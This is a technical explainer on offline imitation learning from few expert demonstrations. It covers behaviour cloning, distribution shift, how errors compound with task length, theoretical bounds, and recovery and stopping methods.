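# Offline imitation learning from few expert demonstrations: why performance degrades and how regularisation methods respond

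## Learning from a fixed set of expert recordings

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill by copying an expert. The expert may be a hand-written controller, another program that already does the task well, or a person steering a robot with a joystick. In offline imitation learning, the program learns only from a fixed set of recordings of the expert. It gets no practice, no further answers from the expert and no score for its attempts. *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching* (Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar, 2020) calls this the strictly batch setting. It arises wherever live experiments are costly, as in medicine and industrial processes.

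The standard method, behaviour cloning (BC), treats the recordings as labelled data and fits a rule that predicts the expert's action from the situation. It often works well with many recordings but badly with only a few. Testing the rule's predictions may not reveal the problem, because the rule can reproduce the recorded actions almost perfectly and still perform badly when it is used to choose actions.

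### States, actions and the imitation gap

A computer that keeps a car in its lane might read the car's heading and distance from the centre line ten times a second, and set the steering angle each time. The reading is the state $s$ and the steering angle is the action $a$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ for each possible action. The horizon $H$ is the number of decisions in a drive, which is 1,000 for a drive of 100 seconds. The record of one drive by the expert, $(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_H,a_H)$, is a demonstration, or trajectory.

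The problem is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, possibly with some randomness. A single camera image would break this assumption because it does not show how fast the car is moving. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, notes that the same algorithms still run on such partial observations, though the missing information may reduce performance.

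To judge a policy, researchers use a reward $r(s,a)$ that the learner never sees. Suppose the car earns one point for every step in its lane. The sum over a drive is the return, and the value of a policy is its expected return:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

The imitation gap is $V(\pi^E)-\mathbb{E}[V(\pi)]$, where $\pi^E$ is the expert's policy and $\pi$ is the learned one. The expectation averages over possible sets of recordings, since a different set would have produced a different policy. If the expert always stays in lane and the learned policy leaves the road for good after 400 steps on average, the gap is 600 points. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) calls the same kind of quantity regret and does not assume that the expert is optimal. A gap of zero therefore means only that the learned policy does as well as the expert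 on average.

### The objective of behaviour cloning

BC starts by cutting the demonstrations up into a single pool $\mathcal{D}$ of state-action pairs. It then looks for the policy parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

This is maximum likelihood estimation. When the actions are a short list, such as left, straight and right, it is the cross-entropy loss familiar from classification. For continuous actions such as a steering angle the usual choice is squared error,

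$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \lVert a-\mu_\theta(s)\rVert^2,$$

where $\mu_\theta(s)$ is the predicted action. The two objectives agree if the policy is a Gaussian around $\mu_\theta(s)$ with a fixed spread $\sigma$, because the negative log-likelihood is then the squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a constant. Both treat the pairs as independent of one another. In a real drive they are not, since each state follows from the one before.

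If the states are few enough to list, no optimiser is necessary and the solution is a matter of counting. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset*, write it separately for each time step; without the time index it is

$$\pi^{BC}(a\mid s)=\begin{cases} n(s,a)/n(s) & \text{if } n(s)>0,\\ 1/|\mathcal{A}| & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

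where $n$ counts appearances in the expert's data and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. The second line is where the difficulty sits. For a state that no demonstration contains, the recordings give no information, and the formula falls back on choosing at random. A neural network does something less crude, extrapolating from states it has seen, but nothing in the objective checks whether the extrapolation is any good.

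### Where a policy spends its time

How much those missing states matter depends on how often the policy gets into them. The occupancy distribution captures this. For a run of $H$ steps it is

$$d^\pi(s,a)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Pr(s_h=s,\,a_h=a\mid\pi).$$

If the car spends 900 of its 1,000 steps within ten centimetres of the centre line, those states carry 0.9 of the occupancy. Much of the literature works with tasks that have no fixed end and uses a discounted version,

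$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\big[\,p_0(s,a)+\gamma\,p_1(s,a)+\gamma^2\,p_2(s,a)+\cdots\big],$$

where $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, counting from zero. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below one, gives later steps less weight, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the total come to one. The names vary. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, call it the stationary distribution, while Jarrett and colleagues call it the occupancy measure and leave out the normalising factor.

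Occupancy and value have a simple relation. With the finite-horizon definition, $V(\pi)=H\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, so for any given learned policy

$$V(\pi^E)-V(\pi)=H\sum_{s,a}\big(d^{E}(s,a)-d^{\pi}(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a),$$

with $d^E$ for the expert's occupancy. A policy whose occupancy equals the expert's has no gap at all, whatever the hidden reward may be. This is why a large family of methods tries to match occupancies and not just actions.

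BC does not do this, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the difference in two lines. Let $\ell(s,\pi)$ be the policy's error in state $s$. One would like to minimise the error over the states that the policy itself visits, but BC minimises it over the states that the expert visited:

$$\text{wanted: } \min_\pi \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}[\ell(s,\pi)] \qquad\qquad \text{BC: } \min_\pi \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{E}}[\ell(s,\pi)].$$

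The policy appears in both the error and the state distribution of the desired objective, so changing the policy also changes the states on which it is evaluated. When the dynamics are unknown, the only way to sample from $d^\pi$ is to run the policy, which the offline setting forbids. If the policy is trained on the expert's state distribution instead, its performance gap to the expert can grow with the square of the horizon in the worst case.

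### An early sighting: ALVINN

Neural-network driving ran into this problem almost at once. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van using a camera and a laser range finder. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau first trained the network on 1,200 computer-generated road images rather than recordings of a human driver. On new simulated images, it chose a curvature within two steps of the correct one on a 45-step scale about 90% of the time. It also drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wood. Pomerleau warned that training on a real driver would require examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving.

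In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes two dangers of training a network on a person's driving. A person who keeps to the middle of the road never demonstrates how to return to it after drifting away. And on a long straight stretch, the network receives nearly identical images, loses what it had learned about curves, and ends up always steering straight ahead.

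To supply the missing situations, software made 14 shifted copies of each camera image, seven to each side in steps of 0.25 metres, and corrected the steering direction of each copy to allow for the displacement. A buffer of 200 road scenes kept the training data varied. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving at four miles per hour, the network could drive the van at up to its top speed of 20 miles per hour. The method relied on knowing what the camera would have shown from a different position and what the right action there would have been, information that is seldom available in other tasks.

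### Asking the expert again

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), proposed by Ross and colleagues, is a more general way to get the missing labels if the expert is still available. It begins like BC, with a policy fitted to the expert's demonstrations. That policy then acts in the environment, sometimes with the expert making some of the decisions in early rounds, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the correct action. DAgger adds these labelled states to the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole dataset, and repeats the cycle.

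DAgger thus trains on states that the learner's own mistakes produce. In the tests that Santana summarises, it failed fewer laps than BC in the racing game Super Tux Kart and got further in Super Mario Bros. But an expert has to label these states. For the lane-keeping car, the expert must look at the view from a vehicle heading into a ditch and give the correct steering angle at each moment. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (Zare, Kebria and colleagues, 2023) reports that such frequent queries tire human experts and lead to inaccurate or late answers, which harm training.

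Other methods don't query the expert but still interact with the environment. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) improves a policy by trial and error until a classifier can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. *Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of interactions GAIL needs at around three million on common simulated walking tasks. Offline imitation learning can neither query the expert nor interact with the environment.

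### How few is few

There is no agreed threshold for "few" demonstrations, and papers count different things. Many experiments use simulated walking and hopping robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, where a full demonstration lasts about 1,000 steps. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019), which introduced the ValueDICE algorithm, treats one expert trajectory as the low-data case, in which behavioural cloning (BC) usually fails to recover the expert's policy. It treats ten trajectories as large data, and BC does recover the policy in that case. Experiments with between one and ten trajectories are common.

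One trajectory can contain very different amounts of data. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) uses a single complete run of 1,000 steps in its main experiments. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) keeps only one step in every 20, which leaves about 50 per demonstration. This practice, called subsampling, can change whether a method succeeds. In *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li and colleagues found that ValueDICE succeeded with a complete trajectory but failed with a subsampled one.

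"Few" can also describe the unlabelled expert data. In the "few-expert" setting of *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026), the dataset mixes 30 unlabelled expert trajectories with a million steps of worse behaviour. The learner also gets one trajectory labelled as expert, which contains states but no actions.

With physical robots, demonstrations are naturally counted as attempts at the task, often made by a person operating the robot remotely. The number of attempts alone is a poor guide to how useful the data is. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes variety across objects and environments from repetition under the same conditions. Fifty recordings of the same grasp from the same starting position may well be less useful than ten from different positions. Theorems also count data in different ways, with some assuming a number of whole trajectories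 and others a number of independently drawn state-action pairs. A drive of 1,000 steps does not provide 1,000 independent pairs, because the steps depend on one another. Foster and colleagues point out that, because of this dependence, longer trajectories do not in general reduce prediction error.

### Overfitting, distribution shift and data mismatch

A policy trained on few recordings can fail for at least three different reasons, which the literature often runs together.

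| Problem | What differs | In the lane-keeping task | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Error on the recorded pairs and error on fresh pairs from the same expert | The network ties its steering to a shadow that happened to fall on the road in the one recorded drive | In expert recordings kept out of training |
| Distribution shift | The states in the expert's recordings and the states the learned policy reaches | The car drifts onto the verge, where the expert never drove | When the policy runs |
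| Data mismatch | The expert's data and the supplementary data used beside it | Half the recordings come from a novice who cuts corners | In a comparison of the datasets, before any training |

Distribution shift begins with an error, since a policy that copied the expert exactly in every state the expert can reach would never leave those states. Overfitting is one source of such errors, so the two tend to appear together when data are scarce, and it is easy to blame the wrong one for a failure. In *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li and colleagues studied MuJoCo tasks where BC had seemed unable to learn from one complete trajectory. A penalty on large network weights brought it close to the expert, so at least some of the earlier failure was due to overfitting. They argue that these tasks give errors little chance to compound because the dynamics are deterministic and the starting positions vary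 little. Conversely, *Physical AI* warns that a policy with low imitation error can still fail once it is in control, because a slightly misaligned grasp can lead to views that no demonstration contains.

Data mismatch arises when researchers supplement scarce expert data with recordings from weaker or unknown policies, as *DexDICE* (2026) describes. Li and colleagues (2023) prove that plain BC on the pooled data can then fall short of the expert however large the pool grows. This can happen when the novice's recordings contain wrong steering for the states in which the expert drives and the proportion of novice data stays the same.

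The terms can mislead because papers use them differently. "Covariate shift" is a general statistical name for a change in the distribution of inputs, but in this field it usually means distribution shift. Seo and colleagues use it in that sense and also for the problem they address, in which every recorded action is the expert's own but the states appear in the wrong proportions. Their example is a set of sensors that record more often in some rooms than in others. This problem closely resembles data mismatch, and it is present before any policy has acted. Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, define distribution shift as the inability to act properly in states absent from training, and they induce it by injecting noise into the environment. Such noise would push even a perfect copy of the expert off course. Doing well in this test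 therefore shows that a method copes with outside disturbances, but how it copes with the consequences of its own errors has to be measured separately.

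## How errors grow with the length of the task

If a driving policy steers wrongly once in a hundred decisions, the reward it loses over a whole drive depends on what follows each wrong decision and on how long the drive lasts. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proved a bound on this loss that grows with the square of the horizon, and most later work starts from that bound. Whether the loss must grow this fast depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

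### One mistake and no way back

Suppose that the lane-keeping policy picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, that each step in the lane earns one point, and that the first wrong action puts the car in a ditch for the rest of the drive. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, since the policy must get $t-1$ steps right and then err. It costs the point for that step and for every later one, $H-t+1$ in all. The expected loss is therefore

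$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)=H-\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}\Big(1-(1-\epsilon)^H\Big).$$

For $H=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the expected loss is about 37 points. If the car returned to its lane immediately after each mistake, it would lose one point per mistake, and the expected loss would be $\epsilon H$, or 1 point.

| Horizon | Error rate | Points lost with no recovery | Points lost with immediate recovery |
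|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 37 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 114 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 0.001 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 368 | 1 |

At an error rate of 0.001, doubling the drive from 100 steps to 200 nearly quadruples the loss. At 0.01, the same doubling only triples the loss, because the loss is closer to its maximum of $H$. The chance of a mistake by step $t$ is at most $t\epsilon$, and adding this up over all steps gives a bound of $\epsilon H(H+1)/2$, which grows quadratically with $H$. The loss is thus at most of order $\min(H,\epsilon H^2)$.

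The theorem does not require mistakes to be independent or equally likely at every step. Let the expert be deterministic, always taking the same action in the same state at the same step, and let $\epsilon$ be the policy's average error rate on states from the expert's drives. Suppose the expert drives while the action the policy would have taken at each step is recorded but not carried out. The expected number of disagreements is $\epsilon H$, so the probability of at least one is at most $\epsilon H$. On a drive with no disagreements, the policy would have driven exactly as the expert did. On any other drive, it loses at most $H$ points. The expected loss is therefore at most $\epsilon H^2$, where one factor of $H$ comes from the number of steps at which a mistake can happen and the other from the most points a drive can lose.

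Ross and colleagues point to two examples in which the loss grows this way. In one, by Kääriäinen, a program learns to predict the next symbol of a sequence from the correct previous symbol, then has to run on its own predictions. By the formula Ross and colleagues give, an error rate of 1% in training leads to about 29 expected mistakes over 100 symbols. The other is Ross and Bagnell's own example, a task with only three states. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because BC solves this task perfectly after a single demonstration, as Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. Ross and Bagnell assumed a policy with error rate $\epsilon$ that BC would not have produced. Their theorem converts an error rate into a loss, but doesn't establish what error rate results from a given number of demonstrations.

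### When the expert can recover

The price of a mistake need not be $H$. Let $Q^E_h(s,a)$ be the expected reward from step $h$ onwards if the car takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert drives from then on. The recoverability parameter is the most that any single wrong action can cost under those conditions:

$$\mu=\max_{s,a,h}\big[Q^E_h(s,\pi^E(s))-Q^E_h(s,a)\big].$$

On a road beside a ditch, $\mu$ is close to $H$, but it is at most about five if the road has a wide, flat verge from which a good driver returns within five steps. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes its version of the parameter as roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake.

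Ross and colleagues proved that a policy with error rate $\epsilon$ loses at most $\mu\epsilon H$. A drive in which the policy steers for $t$ steps before the expert takes over differs in one decision from a drive in which it steers for $t-1$. That decision costs at most $\mu$, and only if the policy departs from the expert at that step. Adding up these differences over all $H$ steps gives the total loss when the policy drives alone instead of the expert. With $\epsilon=0.01$, $H=100$ and $\mu=5$, the loss is at most 5 points.

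But here $\epsilon$ is the error rate on the states the policy itself visits, which an offline learner cannot sample. Swamy and colleagues showed that, for a suitably defined matching error $\epsilon$, a learner that can run its policy and also query the expert has a gap of order $\mu\epsilon H$, while a learner with only the expert's recordings has a gap of order $\epsilon H^2$ in the worst case. In one of their example tasks, a learner that strays into a state the expert never enters can keep making errors for the rest of the run.

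### States missing from the recordings

Rajaraman and colleagues asked what error rate a learner can guarantee from $N$ recorded runs. They studied tabular tasks, which have a finite set $\mathcal{S}$ of states. They allowed the expert to follow a separate rule at every step, so knowing what it does in a state at step 3 doesn't help predict what it does in the same state at step 7.

BC copies the expert wherever some recording contains the state at that step, so with a deterministic expert it can err only where the recordings are silent. If the expert visits a state at a given step with probability $p$, all $N$ recordings miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$. The state therefore adds at most $p(1-p)^N$ to the expected error rate. Common states add little because the recordings almost certainly contain them, and extremely rare ones add little because they hardly ever come up. The worst case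 is $p=1/(N+1)$, where the product is just under $0.37/N$. Adding up over the states gives an error rate of at most about $0.37\,|\mathcal{S}|/N$, and Ross and Bagnell's theorem turns this into a gap of order

$$\min\Big(H,\;\frac{|\mathcal{S}|H^2}{N}\Big).$$

Rajaraman and colleagues then proved that no other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They built a task in which the expert's action always leads to a state drawn at random. The draw usually gives one common state, but it gives each of the $|\mathcal{S}|-2$ rare states with probability $1/(N+1)$. Any other action leads to a dead state with no reward and no exit.

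In an example with 99 recordings of 100 steps each, a tenth of all steps land in one of ten rare states. The chance that all 99 recordings missed a particular rare state at a particular step is $0.99^{99}$, or about 0.37, so the learner has no recorded action for the state it faces on roughly 3.7% of steps. If it guesses between two actions, about 1.8% of steps end the run, and the formula for the ditch gives an expected loss of about 55 points out of 100.

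The proof uses a different task for each dataset size $N$, with rarer states when $N$ is larger, so the rate $|\mathcal{S}|H^2/N$ does not describe how error falls on any one task as data is added. In a fixed task with finitely many states, the chance that a given state is missing from the recordings eventually falls exponentially with the number of recordings. The proof also requires random transitions, and BC has a better rate when transitions are deterministic.

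Querying the expert does not help in this task. A learner that can query sees the expert's action in every state it reaches, but if it takes any other action, it falls into the dead state and learns nothing more for the rest of the run. Its best strategy is to follow the expert throughout, which produces $N$ ordinary demonstrations. DAgger therefore cannot beat BC in the worst case. This result depends on mistakes being irreversible, with $\mu$ close to $H$, so it is not a reason to avoid querying an expert in tasks where recovery is possible.

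If the expert sometimes acts at random, estimating its action frequencies accurately takes many recordings, so an analysis based on the error rate is pessimistic. Rajaraman and colleagues showed that BC's expected gap is still of order $|\mathcal{S}|H^2\log(N)/N$, because a recorded action is a random draw from the expert's policy and, on average over datasets, is as good as a fresh one.

### What knowledge of the dynamics adds

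A driver who knows how the car responds can steer back onto the road without ever having seen anyone do it. Rajaraman and colleagues considered a learner that has the $N$ recordings and also knows every transition probability. Their algorithm for this learner is MIMIC-MD, where MD stands for minimum distance.

1. It splits the recordings at random into two halves.
2. It copies the expert in every state that the first half contains at that step.
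3. In the second half, it finds the runs in which the expert enters a state missing from the first half. It counts how often these runs pass through each state-action pair from that point on.
4. It chooses actions for the missing states so that its own frequencies, which it can compute from the transition probabilities, come as close as possible to those counts.

With a deterministic expert, the gap is at most of order $\min\big(H\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|/N},\;|\mathcal{S}|H^{3/2}/N\big)$. For a run of $H = 100$ steps, replacing $H^2$ with $H^{3/2}$ makes that factor ten times smaller.

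Step 2 matters as much as step 4. If an algorithm estimates the expert's whole state distribution from samples, its error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$. MIMIC-MD has to match only the part of the expert's behaviour that involves missing states, which is of order $|\mathcal{S}|H/N$ and so shrinks as recordings accumulate. Maximum likelihood has no such mechanism, because every policy that copies the recorded actions makes the recordings equally probable.

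Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, showed that MIMIC-MD runs in polynomial time and that no algorithm can improve on $H^{3/2}$ when there are three or more states. Their intuitive explanation is that, without the transitions, the chance that the learner has already strayed from the expert's path grows in proportion to the number of steps so far. Knowing the transitions lets the learner plan its way back, which keeps that chance from building up. Offline learners do not normally know the transitions, but the 2020 paper notes that approximate ones are enough, with an extra loss that depends on how rough the approximation is.

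### One set of weights for all steps

A neural-network policy normally uses the same weights at every step, so what it learns about a state at step 3 also applies when that state appears at step 7. In the example of the ten rare states, if the expert's action depended only on the state, 99 recordings of 100 steps would amount to 9,900 draws. The chance of never seeing a given rare state would then be below $10^{-43}$, so the learner would know what to do in almost every state.

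Foster and colleagues turned this observation into a general theory. They let the learner choose from a class $\Pi$ of policies and assume realisability, meaning that the expert's policy is in the class. They also separate the horizon from the scale of the reward by requiring the total reward of a run to lie between 0 and $R$, so $R=H$ for dense rewards of up to one point per step and $R=1$ for a sparse reward of one point for completing the task. Without this separation, a policy that fails on the same fraction of runs at every horizon would seem to get worse on longer tasks, only because each failure can lose more points.

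Their central result concerns BC with the logarithmic loss, the maximum likelihood objective of ordinary BC. For a deterministic expert, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\pi^E)-V(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

The horizon appears only through $R$ and the size of the class.

The proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the policy and the expert disagree at least once during a run. This probability is the same whichever of them chooses the actions, because both pass through the same states until they first disagree. The expert's recordings therefore provide information about the policy's own runs, and the loss is at most $R\rho$. The older analysis bounded $\rho$ by $H$ times the error rate per step. But each recording is also an independent test of whether a candidate policy ever disagrees with the expert, and a candidate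 that disagrees on a share $\rho$ of runs passes $N$ such tests with probability only $(1-\rho)^N$. With $|\Pi|$ candidates, it follows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, any deterministic policy that passes every test has $\rho$ of at most about $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N$, with no factor of $H$.

That short argument holds only if the policy reproduces every recorded action. If training leaves an error rate of $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ per step, the loss can again be of order $RH\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$. The log-loss version is less sensitive to training error. It bounds a distance between the probability distributions of whole runs, and imperfect training adds only $R$ times the excess log loss per recording.

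The bound can still depend on the horizon $H$ through the size of $\Pi$. A tabular class with one rule for all steps has $\log|\Pi|=|\mathcal{S}|\log|\mathcal{A}|$, and using a separate rule for each step multiplies this by $H$. For 12 states, two actions and $\delta=0.05$, the bound guarantees a loss of at most a tenth of the maximum reward from about 960 recordings if all steps share a rule, but needs about 67,000 if each of 100 steps has its own.

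In the table of rates, $C$ is $\log|\Pi|$ and $C_1$ is the largest such value at a single step. The entries omit constants and minor logarithmic factors.

| Reward | Deterministic expert, shared parameters | Deterministic expert, separate policy per step | Stochastic expert, shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, total at most $R$ | $RC/N$ | $HRC_1/N$ | $R\sqrt{C/N}$ |
| Dense, $R=H$ | $HC/N$ | $H^2C_1/N$ | $H\sqrt{C/N}$ |

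Two entries remain quadratic. With a separate policy for each step and dense rewards, the gap grows as $H^2$, in agreement with Rajaraman and colleagues. With a stochastic expert, the gap grows only as $H$, but it shrinks so slowly with $N$ that the number of recordings needed to keep it below a fixed number of points grows as $H^2$. Foster and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in general, even with three states, two candidate policies and an expert the learner can query. The faster rate that Rajaraman and colleagues obtained for stochastic experts is consistent with this because it is an average over datasets, including some on which the learner happens to beat the expert.

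Recoverability reduces the gap for stochastic experts. Let $\tilde\mu$ be the largest difference, in either direction, that a single action can make to the reward if the expert continues afterwards. The gap is of order $\tilde\mu\sqrt{HC/N}+HC/N$, so for constant $\tilde\mu$ the number of recordings needs to grow only in proportion to $H$. For deterministic experts, recoverability matters mainly to learners that can query the expert. DAgger's bound is $\mu HC/N$, which with shared parameters and dense rewards is no better than plain BC's unless $\mu$ is well below one. With a separate policy for each step, DAgger's bound has $\mu$ in place of one factor of $H$.

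### Testing the horizon in simulation

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction in Walker2d, a MuJoCo task where a two-legged figure has to walk to the right, and BeamRider, an Atari game where the player shoots down enemies. They made the expert deterministic, gave the imitator the same architecture as the expert but with fresh random weights, and scaled the rewards so that the expert averaged one. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps.

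For a given number of recordings, the gap in Walker2d hardly changed with the horizon. In BeamRider it shrank slightly. The authors suspect that this is because longer recordings contain more state-action pairs. That possibility limits what the experiment can establish about scarce data, since with the number of recordings fixed, the longest tasks have ten times as much data as the shortest. If the total number of recorded steps were fixed at $M$ instead, $N$ would be $M/H$ and even the normalised bound would grow in proportion to $H$.

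In two other tasks, the gap grew with the horizon. It rose slightly in a grid game where a car must dodge obstacles to reach a goal, and clearly in a language task where a small transformer must close a string of open brackets in the right order. Both tasks get harder as they get longer. The size of the expert's weights, a rough measure of its complexity, grew with the horizon, much more for the brackets than for the car. The results fit the theory only because $\log|\Pi|$ can grow with the difficulty of the task. So when a practical task gets more complex as it gets longer, the error can still grow with the horizon, even under a horizon-free bound.

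The experiments also suggest that prediction error on held-out expert data may indicate how well a policy will perform, depending on how the error is measured. In one Walker2d training run with 500 recordings of 500 steps, log loss on this data tracked reward closely. Squared error was less reliable, and policies with about the same held-out error earned quite different rewards.

### Where the results part ways

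These papers start from different assumptions, so their results can seem contradictory. One derives a loss that grows quadratically with the length of the task, another proves this growth unavoidable, and a third removes it.

| Result | Taken as given | Gap with dense rewards | With few recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | An error rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's states | $\epsilon H^2$ | Leaves $\epsilon$ open |
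| Rajaraman and colleagues (2020) | A separate choice for every state and step | $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert H^2/N$ | No guarantee until $N$ is of order $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert H$ |
| Foster and colleagues | A deterministic expert inside a class with shared parameters | $HC/N$ | No guarantee until $N$ is several times $C$ |

Which of the last two applies better depends on whether seeing the expert at one step is informative about other steps. In most applications it is, so Foster and colleagues' result usually fits better. But their result also needs realisability, which is a more doubtful assumption. The best policy in the class may still err on a share $\epsilon_0$ of the expert's steps, perhaps because the human demonstrator saw something that the camera did not record. The guarantee for BC that minimises the number of wrong actions then contains a term $RH\epsilon_0$, which is quadratic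 in the horizon $H$ for dense rewards and cannot be improved in general. The log-loss bound stays free of the horizon under a stronger condition, that some policy in the class produces a distribution of whole runs close to the expert's.

Foster and colleagues also stress that querying the expert can help for reasons unrelated to the horizon. In one of their examples, a two-step task, the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but a simple second action repairs any error in the first. A learner that can query the expert only needs to learn the repair, while an offline learner has to learn the complicated rule.

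None of the guarantees is very informative for one to ten demonstrations. With 12 states and 100 steps, the bound of Rajaraman and colleagues stays above the trivial value $H$ until there are more than about 440 recordings. The Walker2d network has roughly 5,700 weights. If every setting of these weights is counted at 32 bits each, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 126,000, and the bound of Foster and colleagues would become informative only after about a million recordings. Finer measures of complexity would lower that figure, but it is far above the few hundred recordings used in experiments. The gap probably arises because the theorems cover the worst policy that fits the data, while training picks a particular one. Many policies fit a small dataset, so a method that changes which one training picks may improve results considerably without violating any of the lower bounds.

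All the bounds in the table treat an action as either right or wrong. Predictions of continuous actions, such as steering angles, are nearly always slightly off, and these errors can grow exponentially with the horizon.

### Stopping before the mistake

A learner can also limit the damage from a mistake by stopping before it enters states where it has no reliable guidance. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies this option for policies that must work under changed dynamics, such as a car trained on dry roads and then sent into snow. The learner has ordinary demonstrations from the training environment, but only the expert's state sequences, without the actions, from the test environment. It must rarely stop in the training environment, and it must perform about as well as the expert in the test environment until it stops.

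The SeqRejectron algorithm starts with all the policies that reproduce the recorded actions. It selects one to control the run and a few others as validators, and it stops the run as soon as any validator would choose a different action. Because all these policies fit the recordings, a disagreement marks a state in which the recordings do not determine what the expert would do. The algorithm uses states from the test environment to select validators that disagree early enough, and a small set is sufficient whatever the horizon or the size of the policy class.

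For deterministic policies, both the stopping rate in training and the loss before stopping, as a share of the maximum cost, are of order $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/N}$ with $N$ recordings of each kind. As in Foster and colleagues' result, the horizon matters only through the policy class and the reward scale. The slower dependence on $N$ is unavoidable up to logarithmic factors. For stochastic policies, where small differences are normal at every step, the learner adds up the differences and stops when the total exceeds a budget.

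Goel and colleagues tested a practical approximation in five simulated environments with 30 demonstrations each. When the policy stopped, the expert took over. They measured how much of the gap between the unaided policy and the expert was closed by the expert's help under the changed dynamics.

| Environment | Share of the gap closed | Runs stopped in the training environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 99.8% | 2.4% |
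| Crazy Climber | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | 51% | 1.6% |

Choosing validators carefully clearly helped only in Pendulum. There, with stops limited to 5% of training runs, the algorithm left 0.2% of the gap, compared with 27% for validators picked at random from the same pool. In the other four environments, random validators and a simple vote among the pool did about as well. Whether the validators could disagree at all mattered more than how they were chosen. In BipedalWalker, validators trained to differ from the driver on the test states closed 51% of the gap, while plain copies trained on resampled recordings closed 16%.

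Much of this improvement comes from the expert's own actions after taking over, and the method assumes that the expert can take over at any moment without penalty. The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the policy stops in the test environment, where a large change might halt nearly every run. The method depends on problem states looking different from those in the training recordings. When Goel and colleagues gave the walker a single shove at the start of an episode, stopping closed none of the gap, because the states that followed resembled the recorded ones.

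## Why continuous actions can make errors grow exponentially

If every small difference between the learned policy's steering angle and the expert's counts as a mistake, the policy's error rate is 1, and Ross and Bagnell's bound of $\epsilon H^2$ exceeds the most that a run can lose. A useful guarantee must account for the size of the errors and how the system amplifies or dampens them. Small errors can grow exponentially even in a system that would settle without any control input.

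### Why exact matching fails

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes a simple estimation problem in which the expert's action is an unknown function of one number between 0 and 1, with a slope of at most 1. The learner sees the exact action at $n$ random points. Its typical error can fall to order $1/n$, but in the worst case its chance of predicting the exact action at a new point is zero, however large $n$ is.

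The logarithmic loss has the same difficulty. A Gaussian policy spreads its probability over a continuous range, so any single angle has probability zero. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) points out that the policy therefore disagrees with a deterministic expert at least once in a run with probability 1, which raises the horizon-free bound of Foster and colleagues to its trivial value of $H$.

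The alternative is to measure the size of each error. Suppose changing one action by a small amount changes the total cost of the run by at most $B$ times that amount when the learned policy chooses all later actions. The learner's loss is then at most $B$ times the sum of its action errors on the expert's states. Whether $B$ stays small on long runs depends on how stable the system is.

### Stability with and without feedback

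Open-loop control applies a sequence of actions fixed in advance, whereas closed-loop control uses a policy to compute each action from the current state. A system is open-loop stable if the effects of a disturbance die out without corrective feedback, and closed-loop stable under a given policy if they die out when that policy chooses the actions.

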